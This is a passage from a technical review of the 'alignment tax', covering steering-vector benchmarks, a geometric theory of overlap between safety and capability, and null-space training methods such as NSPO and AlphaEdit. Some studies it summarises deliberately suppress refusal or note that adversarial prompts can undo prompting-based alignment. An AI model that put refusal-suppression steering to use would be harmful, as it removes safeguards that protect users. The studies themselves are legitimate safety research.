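The broadest comparison is SteerScope, an October 2026 test suite described in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026). Yang and colleagues evaluated 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. The methods included mean-difference vectors, directions from sparse autoencoders, vectors trained by gradient descent, and networks that generate a new vector for each concept. The comparison also included low-rank adapters, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompt. For the main prompting baseline, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a short instruction for each concept.

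The suite has 15 metrics. One rates how clearly an answer expresses the target concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects:

- **Language and ability:** fluency, relevance to the instruction, exact instruction following, language understanding (SuperGLUE), knowledge (MMLU) and easy mathematics problems (MATH).
- **Safety and reliability:** truthfulness, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

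The remaining three cover how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the amount and choice of training data.

Yang and colleagues combined the side effects into one score by dividing the change in each of the eleven metrics by that metric's range and averaging the results. A score of 0.10 means the metrics got worse by an average of 10% of their ranges. Five of the metrics concern safety and reliability, so the score covers more than the alignment tax.

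On both models, any activation method that expressed the target concept more strongly than the written prompt also had larger combined side effects. A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, learns a direction and adjusts its strength for each token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. A developer who needs a stronger effect than a prompt can produce might accept the larger side effects.

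Weighting the metrics equally is debatable, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. When every set of weights was equally likely, no other method beat prompting on both effect and side effects in 99.83% of draws for the 2B model and 99.92% for the 9B model. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, these figures dropped to about 89% and 92%. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

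Results for the 2B model on 50 concepts show how much the methods differ. All the scores behind these figures run from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Low-rank adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
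| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The plain mean-difference vector had a third of the prompt's effect and reduced relevance more than twice as much. Methods that learn their vectors by training generally did better than those that compute them directly from activations. The target effect often remained in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, but relevance fell more than in English for 11 of the 13 methods that Yang and colleagues compared.

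Side effects usually grew with steering strength, but weak steering sometimes improved other scores. To find out why, Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors on the 2B model and retested its knowledge. Some of the gains disappeared or turned into losses. If any small disturbance could produce the gains, the reversed vectors would have produced them too, so the gains more likely came from a connection between the concept being steered and the questions.

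Most of these concepts are not moral values. Yang and colleagues drew all 500 from a list of sparse-autoencoder features covering text, code and mathematics. The models were also instructed to mention the concept even where it was out of place, which makes some loss of relevance almost inevitable. Honesty doesn't require a model to change the subject, so the loss of ability from steering for it could be quite different. A later section covers more relevant experiments, which use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values.

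Prompting also performed better in an earlier study that included a much larger model. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Auto Steer takes a description such as "be empathetic", finds sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish examples with the trait from examples without it, and sets their strengths. Sprejer and colleagues applied 14 descriptions, mostly of style, while Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 171 MMLU questions. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer matched the description.

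| | No steering | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: match to description | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B: accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B: match to description | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B: accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but accuracy was 20 points lower on the small model and 13.5 points lower on the large one. These figures are averages, and accuracy varied widely between traits. On the 8B model, steering for a concise style left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering for an educational style cut it to 24.7%, about the level of guessing.

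Some of this loss may be due to formatting, since Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required tag. But they note that text without the tag was usually incoherent, so those answers would probably have been of little use anyway. A more serious limitation is that they tested only the tool's default strength. If the loss of ability grows with the square of the strength, a setting half as strong might have kept much of the effect with far less loss.

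Prompts have weaknesses that neither comparison tests. Wolf and colleagues cite their earlier theoretical work, which shows that a sufficiently long adversarial prompt can undo alignment that relies on prompting. Under their assumptions, a large enough steering vector overcomes any such prompt, but steering that strongly also reduces helpfulness the most. Steering also has an adjustable strength, whereas it is hard to ask in words for exactly 20% more caution.

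### How far a model can go within a budget

Raj's November 2026 study uses that dial. It sets a limit on the acceptable loss of ability and looks for the largest change in behaviour within that limit. Repeating the search at several limits traces what Raj calls a behaviour–capability frontier. The study covers Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

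Raj first chose the best layer for each behaviour, then tried strengths from −2 to 2. A strength qualified only if the losses on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag all stayed within the limit, even at the pessimistic end of the statistical uncertainty. Raj then fixed the setting and tested it on new questions. He steered each behaviour up and down in four models, for a total of 56 cases.

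| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

A setting held up only if it kept its effect on behaviour and stayed within the permitted loss of ability. At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect, but only 9 stayed within the permitted loss. Raj cautions that a 1-point limit is hard to confirm with about 1,500 questions, and that some of these failures may reflect cautious statistics more than real damage.

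Steering had a moderate effect on behaviour, raising the probability of the intended answer on new questions by an average of 12.4 percentage points across all the selected settings. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors that Raj built from the same examples after randomly swapping which member of a pair was labelled as having the trait.

Steering did more harm to abilities outside the protected set. With the settings chosen to meet Raj's 3-point limit on the protected tests, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves by writing out its working. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63%, and it rose more where the relative strength was higher. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, so the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases,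 but the average is still more than three times Raj's limit. All three protected tests are multiple-choice. A written solution has many steps at which a disturbed activation can cause an error, so multiple-choice tests may understate the tax.

They may also overstate the benefit. Raj had the models write free-form answers, which a language model then scored from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour. Sycophancy changed as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering in either direction.

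### Side effects on other values

A steering vector can leave general capability intact and still change values the developer didn't mean to change. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used the methods to reduce hallucination, reduce social bias or suppress refusal, and measured the effects on 18 datasets in nine areas. Suppressing refusal deliberately makes a model less safe, and they included it to see what else changes when a safety behaviour is removed.

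They call the unintended changes entanglement and summarise them as

entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all untargeted datasets)

Squaring gives large changes extra weight and stops rises and falls from cancelling out. If the score on one dataset changes by 10 points and the score on another stays the same, the result is about 7 points, while a plain average would be 5.

Social behaviours such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting degraded the most, by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal reduced scores on everyday moral judgements by up to 26%, although the effect was severe in Llama-3.1-8B and negligible in Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' agreement with political statements, by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. The direction depended on the model, so a developer couldn't have predicted it from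 the vector's purpose.

Average entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2%, whereas Raj found a drop in mathematics. One likely reason for the difference is that Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Their reasoning tests were also multiple-choice, like the ones on which Raj kept losses small. Without the filter, steering affected refusal and hallucination more strongly, but entanglement often more than doubled.

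Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition causes these side effects, but they didn't trace which features overlapped. They had more success reducing the effects by steering only when a prompt resembled those that needed it. For refusal, this conditional version was as effective as unfiltered steering, with entanglement close to the filtered level. It worked less well for bias, because the prompts that needed steering looked too much like ordinary ones, so the rule often turned steering on when it shouldn't have.

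## What orthogonality can and cannot guarantee

Steering for one value may disturb something else because the two share directions in the model's activations. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) turns this explanation into a formula. If safety and general capability both correspond to directions, the angle between them determines how much capability the model loses from a safety change and how much safety a developer can gain without losing any capability.

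### The angle between safety and capability

Young considers the activations at a single layer and defines four quantities:

- The safety direction v is a vector of length 1. Moving an activation along v makes the model safer.
- Each capability has a direction c, also of length 1, which points the way the model's score on that capability rises fastest. Together, these directions generate the capability subspace C.
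- B is the greatest length allowed for δ, the change in the activations. It stands in for the KL penalty in RLHF, which also limits how far a model can move.
- The tax rate τ is the squared length of v's projection onto C. It is 0 when v is at right angles to every capability and 1 when v lies entirely inside C.

To first order, the safety gain, Δ_S, is the inner product of v and δ, and the change in a capability, Δ_C, is the inner product of c and δ.

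With one capability, v splits into a part along c and a part along u, a direction of length 1 at right angles to c:

v = (cos α)c + (sin α)u

Here α is the angle between v and c. Suppose the developer decides in advance how much the capability may change. That fixes the component of δ along c at Δ_C, and by Pythagoras at most √(B² − Δ_C²) is left for u. Spending all of it on u gives the largest possible safety gain:

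Δ_S = Δ_C cos α + sin α √(B² − Δ_C²)

This trade-off curve is part of an ellipse. Setting Δ_C to zero leaves a gain of B sin α, which equals B√(1 − τ) because τ = cos² α for a single capability. Young shows that B√(1 − τ) is also the largest free gain for a subspace of many capabilities.

For example, take B = 1 and a cosine of −0.5, with c at (1, 0) and v at (−0.5, 0.866). A push along v raises safety by 1 unit and lowers capability by 0.5 units. Projection sets the first entry to zero, leaving (0, 0.866), which raises safety by only 0.75 because the push is now shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 gives (0, 1), which raises safety by 0.866 and leaves capability unchanged to first order. The developer therefore loses about 13% of the original safety gain. At a cosine of −0.9, the same procedure keeps less than half of the gain.

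| Cosine between safety and capability | Tax rate | Capability change from a direct push | Safety gain from a projected, rescaled push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 0.995 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| −0.9 | 0.81 | −0.9 | 0.436 |
| +0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.866 |

The direct push gains 1 unit of safety in every row.

A developer can also choose an update partway between the orthogonal one and the direct push. At a cosine of −0.5, accepting a capability loss of 0.1 raises the safety gain from 0.866 to 0.912. Going from a loss of 0.4 to the direct push's 0.5 adds only 0.006, so backing away slightly from the direct push gives up almost no safety.

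The last row of the table shows a weakness of the tax rate. Squaring removes the sign, so cosines of +0.5 and −0.5 both give a rate of 0.25, although safety and capability improve together in the first case and conflict in the second. When the cosine is positive, projection removes a gain in capability. Young's discussion of this is inconsistent. It describes an angle near 0° as the regime in which capability falls almost as much as safety rises, but at 0° the formula gives Δ_S = Δ_C, so both rise together. The conflict is worst at 180°. Elsewhere, Young recognises the favourable case and calls it a "negative tax".

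The sign of the cosine matters in practice too. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) compares steering vectors with the refusal direction in six models. The more closely a vector points towards refusal, the more it tends to lower the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so a squared cosine couldn't distinguish vectors that make a model safer from those that make it easier to misuse.

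Each capability has its own tax rate, which is the squared cosine of the angle between its direction and v. The theory is attractive in practice mainly because a developer could measure these angles before training and predict which skills will suffer. But the joint rate can be high even when each individual rate is low. Suppose two skills have the directions (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1), and v is (0, 1). Each skill has a rate of only 1%, but the two directions span the plane, so v lies inside the capability subspace and the joint rate is 100%. Protecting both skills exactly therefore rules out any safety gain, even though a unit step along v would lower one skill by only 0.1 and raise the other by the same amount. As more skills are protected, the safety gain lost to projection can become much larger than the tax it prevents.

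### Accidental overlap and overlap rooted in the data

Superposition makes some overlap between directions unavoidable. A space of d dimensions can contain at most d directions at exact right angles to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) points out that the number of almost orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with d, so a model can store many more features than it has dimensions if the features interfere with each other a little.

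The interference between unrelated features should shrink as models get wider. *MIMONets* (2023) gives an upper limit on the chance that the angle between two random vectors, with entries of 1 or −1, differs from 90° by more than 20°. The limit falls from 78.5% in 16 dimensions to 4.7% in 64, and language models' activations usually have thousands of dimensions.

Young uses this to predict how the alignment tax changes with width. If m capabilities are unrelated to safety and point in random directions, each adds 1/d to the tax rate on average, so

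τ ≈ τ₀ + m/d

where τ₀ comes from overlap rooted in the data. Suppose τ₀ is 0.09 and there are 100 unrelated capabilities. The tax rate is about 0.19 at a width of 1,000 and 0.10 at a width of 10,000, but it never falls below 0.09. If the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the width, even the accidental part stops shrinking.

Young suggests persuasive writing as an example of overlap that comes from the data. Persuasion and manipulation both require understanding what the reader believes and which arguments will sway them, so a wider model may not separate the two. Knowledge of chemistry may overlap in the same way with the ability to plan the synthesis of dangerous compounds.

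There is decent evidence that accidental overlap shrinks as models get wider, although this evidence doesn't come from safety directions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the vectors that language models use to score each possible next token. Across four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly in inverse proportion to width. The decline may begin only once a model is wide enough. In the toy model in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), error falls in inverse proportion to width only above a critical width, which grows with the number of active features.

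The evidence for lasting overlap is more mixed. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and reconstruct records of which of 10,000 words appeared in a passage. The networks gave overlapping directions to words that often occur together, so that "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". This overlap was useful, which supports Young's view that data can cause it. But clusters of related words were clear at a width of 200 and weaker at 800, unless training also penalised large weights. In a smaller test with 12 features, the overlap disappeared when the width reached 12. Overlap caused by the data may therefore be permanent only while features outnumber dimensions, as is probably normal in a language model.

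### Tests of the theory

For future work, Young proposes measuring the tax on each task in models of increasing width from one family, to see which taxes keep falling and which level off. Nobody appears to have run this experiment yet.

The nearest results concern model size rather than width. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews them and concludes that the tax shrinks as models grow, within the families studied. In one study, RLHF reduced the ability of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved that of models with 13 billion and 52 billion. The evidence is thin because most comparisons in the review cover only two to five sizes. There are also exceptions. Adding a prompt caused a small tax on Lambada that didn't depend on model size, and when InstructGPT models were trained without replay, the largest lost the most on reading comprehension.

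In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers about company filings, using DPO with an added term that kept the preferred answers likely. Over eight runs, accuracy fell by an average of 0.55 points on extracting details from a filing, 3.52 points on writing tool calls and 30 points on sorting requests into five categories. Yuan suggests these uneven losses may be an instance of Young's theory, but says the idea is untested beyond the three tasks.

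The pattern is weak evidence that safety and capability overlap. The training pairs rewarded correct tool choices and long analytical answers, not safety, and the sorting task required only a label. A change in answering habits could explain much of the pattern without any such overlap. A stronger test would be to predict each task's loss from angles measured before training.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) measures how much a steering vector overlaps with directions relevant to capability. In one comparison, a method called inference-time intervention had more overlap than contrastive activation addition. It lost 11.25 points of accuracy on the capability test, while contrastive activation addition gained 1.5 points. This fits the theory that more overlap does more harm to capability, but two methods are too few to establish a relationship.

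Young also shows that several earlier findings fit the theory, including Lin and colleagues' success with model averaging, but doesn't count them as evidence because other theories would fit them too. One of Lin and colleagues' results fits the theory badly. A model moved 80% of the way back to its pre-RLHF weights kept all of its reward, but if safety gains were proportional to the size of the change, it should have lost 80% of the gain. RLHF had probably moved the model beyond the range in which a linear theory is accurate.

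### What a first-order guarantee leaves out

Young's "free" gain is free only to first order. Let L be the model's error on a capability, g its gradient and Δ a change in the weights. For a fairly small change,

change in error ≈ gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

The Hessian matrix H measures the curvature of the error, which is how the gradient changes from point to point. Making Δ orthogonal to g sets the first term to zero but does not eliminate the second.

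In a model with two weights, the error could have a gradient of (0.01, 0) and curve only along the second weight, with a curvature of 20. A change of (0.1, 0.1) would then raise the error by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 through the gradient and by ½ × 20 × 0.1² = 0.1 through the curvature. Projecting out the gradient direction removes the first entry of the change, which prevents about 1% of the damage. The curvature term shrinks with the square of the change, so it would be the smaller of the two if both entries were reduced equally to below 0.001. A method can therefore look harmless in a test with tiny updates and still do damage over a full training run.

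Curvature is especially likely to dominate the change in loss after good training, because training ends where the gradient is close to zero. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) uses this to explain why the Hessian governs how much a model forgets when it later learns something else. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, so every direction is orthogonal to it and projecting it out gives no protection.

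However, a language model isn't at a minimum of the loss for each of its skills. Suppose the gradient for mathematics is (2, 0) and the gradient for translation is (−2, 0). Their average is zero, but each skill's loss still has a large first-order term. Removing the average from a safety gradient would leave it unchanged and protect neither skill. Removing the part that lies along the two separate gradients would protect both to first order. The protection from a method such as OGPSA, which subtracts the capability part of each safety gradient, therefore depends on the tasks in its reference data and on whether it averages their gradients.

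*A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) writes the change in error over a training step exactly, as the first-order prediction plus a remainder, which is a weighted average of the curvature along the whole step. If the first-order prediction is a 0.02 decrease in error and the remainder is 0.05, the step raises the error by 0.03. Checking the curvature at one point isn't enough to rule out such an increase.

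The most detailed argument about curvature concerns the reverse problem, in which training on an ordinary task makes a model less safe. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety depends on a small set of sensitive directions. The first updates for the ordinary task are almost orthogonal to these directions, but the curvature of the task's error then bends the path of training towards them. Under the paper's assumptions, this drift grows at least as fast as the square of training time in the early stages. The damage to safety grows with the square of the drift, and therefore at least as fast as the fourth power of training time.

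If no update has a component in a fixed subspace, the sum of the updates has none either, whatever path training takes. Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projection and other first-order defences address only the start of training, which seems too strong for a method that projects every update. The remaining dangers are that the sensitive directions change as the weights move, and that curvature outside the protected subspace does damage.

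*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) supports part of this argument with experiments. It reports that conflicting gradients are enough to explain a loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning, but that models can lose about as much safety without them. The accompanying change in curvature is concentrated in late layers. Both studies are about losing safety rather than general capability, but the same expansion also applies to capability.

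An alternative to requiring orthogonality is to limit the damage a change does. *The Geometry of Forgetting* approximates the loss of alignment from a change δ as ½δᵀFδ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's answers are to changes in each direction. Limiting this loss keeps δ within an ellipsoid, which allows larger changes in directions that affect the answers less.

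Sensitivity also affects which directions are at right angles in Young's theory. Suppose the KL penalty restricts movement along the second axis twice as strongly as movement along the first. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles in ordinary coordinates. After Young's rescaling, which makes the penalty equal in all directions, they become (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), with a cosine of 0.6. The tax rate rises from 0 to 0.36, and the free gain falls to 80% of the largest possible gain.

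### Orthogonal to what?

Methods described as orthogonal may make a change orthogonal to quite different things. Even if each method worked exactly, the guarantees would differ.

A sufficiently small update that is orthogonal to the capability gradients leaves the measured error on the protected tasks the same. This guarantee weakens as the update grows. Even a small update may change the model's answers and its performance on tasks outside the reference data.

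*Orthogonality to the activations of ordinary inputs* can give a much stronger guarantee. If a weight change ΔW satisfies ΔWx = 0 for an input vector x, the matrix's output for x stays exactly the same, however large ΔW is. For example, a ΔW with rows (0, 5) and (0, −3) has no effect on (1, 0) or (2, 0). If every changed matrix has this property for all the inputs it receives when the model processes a text, the first changed layer passes on the same activations as before, so each later layer also receives the same inputs and the final answer stays the same. Curvature therefore doesn't matter for that text.

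The same ΔW can still affect an ordinary input that differs slightly from the reference data. For example, it adds (0.5, −0.3) to the output for the input (1, 0.1). Collecting more reference data helps, but once its activations span every dimension, only ΔW = 0 satisfies the condition. In practice, methods such as NSPO, a form of reinforcement learning, must choose which directions to protect and accept small errors in the rest.

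*Orthogonality to the main directions of the weights* protects the input directions that a weight matrix amplifies most. If the protection is exact, any input built entirely from those directions gives the same output as before. But ordinary text may not use those directions. If a matrix multiplies the first entry of its input by 10 and the second by 1, its main direction is (1, 0). If the activations for mathematics problems all lie along (0, 1), protecting the main direction does nothing for mathematics. Research on low-rank adapters often uses this kind of geometry, and it needs separate evidence that the main directions carry general capability.

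*Orthogonality to other value vectors* means that adding a vector for honesty doesn't change an activation's component along, say, the vector for caution at that layer. It doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its general capability. Later layers can also still mix the two vectors. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with two exactly orthogonal directions that both control refusal. Removing either direction from the activations weakened the other in later layers. A stricter training objective, which penalised any change that removing one direction caused in the other across the layers, worked better. In Gemma 2 2B, the resulting pair barely affected each other.

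*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that quantities measured along orthogonal directions can still be statistically dependent. For instance, if all activations have length 1, an activation with a first entry close to 1 must have a second entry close to 0, so knowing one entry tells us something about the other even though their axes are orthogonal.

Protecting general capability can even create a conflict between two orthogonal values. If the inner product of the two value vectors is ρ, and their cosines with a protected capability are a and b, Young shows that the cosine between the parts left after projection is

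(ρ − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose the directions for honesty and caution are orthogonal (ρ = 0), and each has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction for mathematics. After the projection, the cosine between honesty and caution is −0.36/0.64, or about −0.56, so pushing the model towards one value now pushes it away from the other. If their cosines with mathematics are 0.6 and −0.6 instead, the cosine between them becomes about +0.56, and protecting mathematics makes the two values easier to improve together.

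## Reinforcement learning confined to a null space

Null-Space constrained Policy Optimization (NSPO) uses reinforcement learning to train a model for safety while keeping each weight change nearly orthogonal to the activations of ordinary inputs. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two open models that already refused most harmful requests.

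NSPO builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The scores came from Llama-Guard-4-12B, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe. Standard GRPO also penalises divergence from the original model, but NSPO drops that penalty and projects the gradients instead.

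### Building the projection

The method handles each weight matrix W separately:

1. Run ordinary text through the original model and record every input vector that W receives. These vectors become the columns of a matrix K. Niu and colleagues used 1,000 random examples from common-sense, mathematics and coding datasets.
2. Multiply K by its transpose. The result, KKᵀ, has one row and one column per entry of an input vector, so it stays the same size however much text goes in.
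3. Decompose KKᵀ into eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to one another. Each has an eigenvalue, equal to the sum of the squared components of the reference inputs along that direction. An eigenvalue of zero means that no reference input uses the direction at all.
4. Keep the directions with eigenvalues below 0.0005. If they form the columns of a matrix U, the projection matrix is P = UUᵀ.
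5. During training, replace each gradient G for this weight matrix with GP.

The proof that this protects the reference inputs takes one line. If an update D satisfies DK = 0, then

(W + D)K = WK + DK = WK

so the matrix gives the same outputs for K as before.

For example, let W have rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and let the reference inputs be (1, 1) and (2, 2). Then KKᵀ has rows (5, 5) and (5, 5). Its eigenvalue is 10 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), so P projects onto (1, −1) and has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Suppose G, the change that would raise the safety reward fastest, has rows (4, 0) and (1, 3). The update D = GP then has rows (2, −2) and (−1, 1), and W + D has rows (4, −1) and (−1, 4).

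| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), in the reference data | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (2, 2), in the reference data | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
| (1, 0.9), close to the reference data | (2.9, 2.7) | (3.1, 2.6) |
| (1, 0), a harmful request | (2, 0) | (4, −1) |

The update changes the response to the harmful request but not the outputs for the two reference inputs. It also slightly changes the output for an ordinary input that was not in the sample.

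### Why safety can still improve

Projection removes part of the gradient, but what remains can't point against the safety objective, because the inner product of G and GP equals the squared length of GP and so is never negative. In the example, this inner product is 4 × 2 + 0 × (−2) + 1 × (−1) + 3 × 1 = 10, while the inner product of G with itself is 26. To first order, a projected step therefore improves the safety objective 38% as much as an unprojected one with the same step size.

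Niu and colleagues prove this in general and conclude that NSPO still guarantees a direction of improvement for a small enough step. But the inner product can be zero, so the theorem rules out a first-order loss of safety without guaranteeing a gain. For example, if G had rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), its projection would be zero and training wouldn't change the weights.

Training confined to a null space can make a model safer only if harmful requests differ from ordinary text in directions that ordinary text barely uses, even though both contain mostly the same words. The experiments suggest that they differ enough, since both models became much safer.

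### Where the guarantee weakens

Outputs are preserved from layer to layer only if every changed matrix satisfies its own constraint. If training changes an early layer without such a constraint, an input that used to reach the example matrix as (1, 1) may arrive as (1, 0.9) and no longer give (3, 3). The same problem arises if training changes parameters outside the projected matrices, such as the scales in normalisation layers.

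The constraint also has to hold for the final weight update. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each entry of a gradient separately. A projected row of (3, −4) is orthogonal to the input (4, 3), but Adam's first step would turn it into roughly (1, −1), which is not orthogonal to that input. An implementation that uses Adam therefore has to project after the rescaling.

Even then, the null space is approximate. A sample of 1,000 texts probably contains far more tokens than the 4,096 entries in a typical input vector of Llama3-8B, so few directions, if any, have an eigenvalue of exactly zero. The threshold of 0.0005 also admits directions in which the reference inputs have small components. If s is the square root of the sum of D's squared entries, the outputs for the whole reference sample can change by up to √0.0005 × s, or about 0.022s, measured the same way.

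That is a small fraction, but s may be large. If harmful requests also have only small components along the permitted directions, the weights must move a long way to change the model's response to them. This fits Niu and colleagues' visualisations of Qwen, in which NSPO moved the weights further than GRPO did, with or without the divergence penalty. On prompts about general tasks, NSPO shifted the activations about as much as GRPO with the penalty and less than GRPO without it. The visualisations are two-dimensional maps that distort distances, so the comparison is rough, but exact preservation would have produced no shift on protected inputs.

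Strictly, NSPO preserves only the outputs for K, and only when DK is exactly zero, though Niu and colleagues conclude that it preserves the model's core capabilities. For a new mathematics problem, it preserves the output to the extent that the problem's activations lie in directions the sample already covers.

### From editing facts to training for safety

NSPO takes its projection from knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model without retraining it. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) estimates K from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, decomposes KKᵀ in the same way and keeps the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01. It then computes each edit directly instead of training with gradients. Fang and colleagues suggested that null-space projection might also improve a model's safety without degrading its other abilities, which is what NSPO tries to do. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng et al.,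 2026) applies the null-space constraint to activation steering, which a later section covers.

Gradient projection predates NSPO. Adam-NSCL, a 2021 method, trains an image classifier on a series of tasks and confines each new task's updates to the approximate null space of the earlier tasks' features. *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021) writes the update as the gradient multiplied by a null-space projection matrix, which is also the central step of NSPO. According to *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for training on successive tasks, this restriction limits how much the network can learn from new tasks.

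Adam-NSCL didn't prevent forgetting in practice. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) reports that its accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 3.0 to 7.2 points across three image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by about as much, 2.8 to 6.7 points, with elastic weight consolidation, which only penalises changes to important weights. However, Adam-NSCL's overall accuracy was about 4 to 7 points higher.

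AlphaEdit's results show a similar gap between the guarantee and the outcome. After 2,000 edits, Llama3-8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the edited facts, and its scores on six general language tests held up after 3,000 edits. But the edits also affected related facts that should have stayed the same. The model favoured the correct answer on 89.5% of questions about similar subjects before the edits and 67.9% after. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) found nearly the same drop when they repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*.

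Suresh and Hariharan then extended the test to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, only about half of the edits still worked in any of the four models they tested, and by 10,000 Llama3-8B's score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1. They suggest that the null space may have filled up, because AlphaEdit tries to protect earlier edits as well as the original sample, so each round leaves less room for the next. But GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, recovered to a 97.8% success rate at 10,000 edits, and they couldn't tell whether the recovery was real or an artefact of the evaluation.

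AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, where fewer than half of the edits worked after 2,000 had been made. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is differences in architecture, including a normalisation step that Gemma-2 applies after the edited layer. That step could distort an edit, but it shouldn't by itself stop AlphaEdit from preserving K, because normalising an unchanged output gives an unchanged result. NSPO's two test models come from families on which AlphaEdit worked well, so those tests don't show how NSPO would do on Gemma-2 or Phi-3.

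### Results on Llama and Qwen

Niu and colleagues trained NSPO on about 11,000 examples, or 40% of PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers that experts had labelled for safety and helpfulness. They trained the competing methods on the full dataset. In a separate test on Qwen, using all of the data made almost no difference to NSPO's results.

Both models became safer on all seven safety benchmarks. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 13.83% to 0.50% in Qwen and from 7.50% to 0.18% in Llama. On SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of unsafe request, the rate roughly halved, but Qwen still complied with 19.5% of the requests and Llama with 16.8%.

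General capability changed much less:

| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 63.79 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.74 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 23.18 | 22.47 | 27.72 | 27.68 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 27.55 | 27.10 | 74.80 | 75.05 |
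| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 5.70 | 5.00 | 37.80 | 39.00 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 13.37 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.05 |

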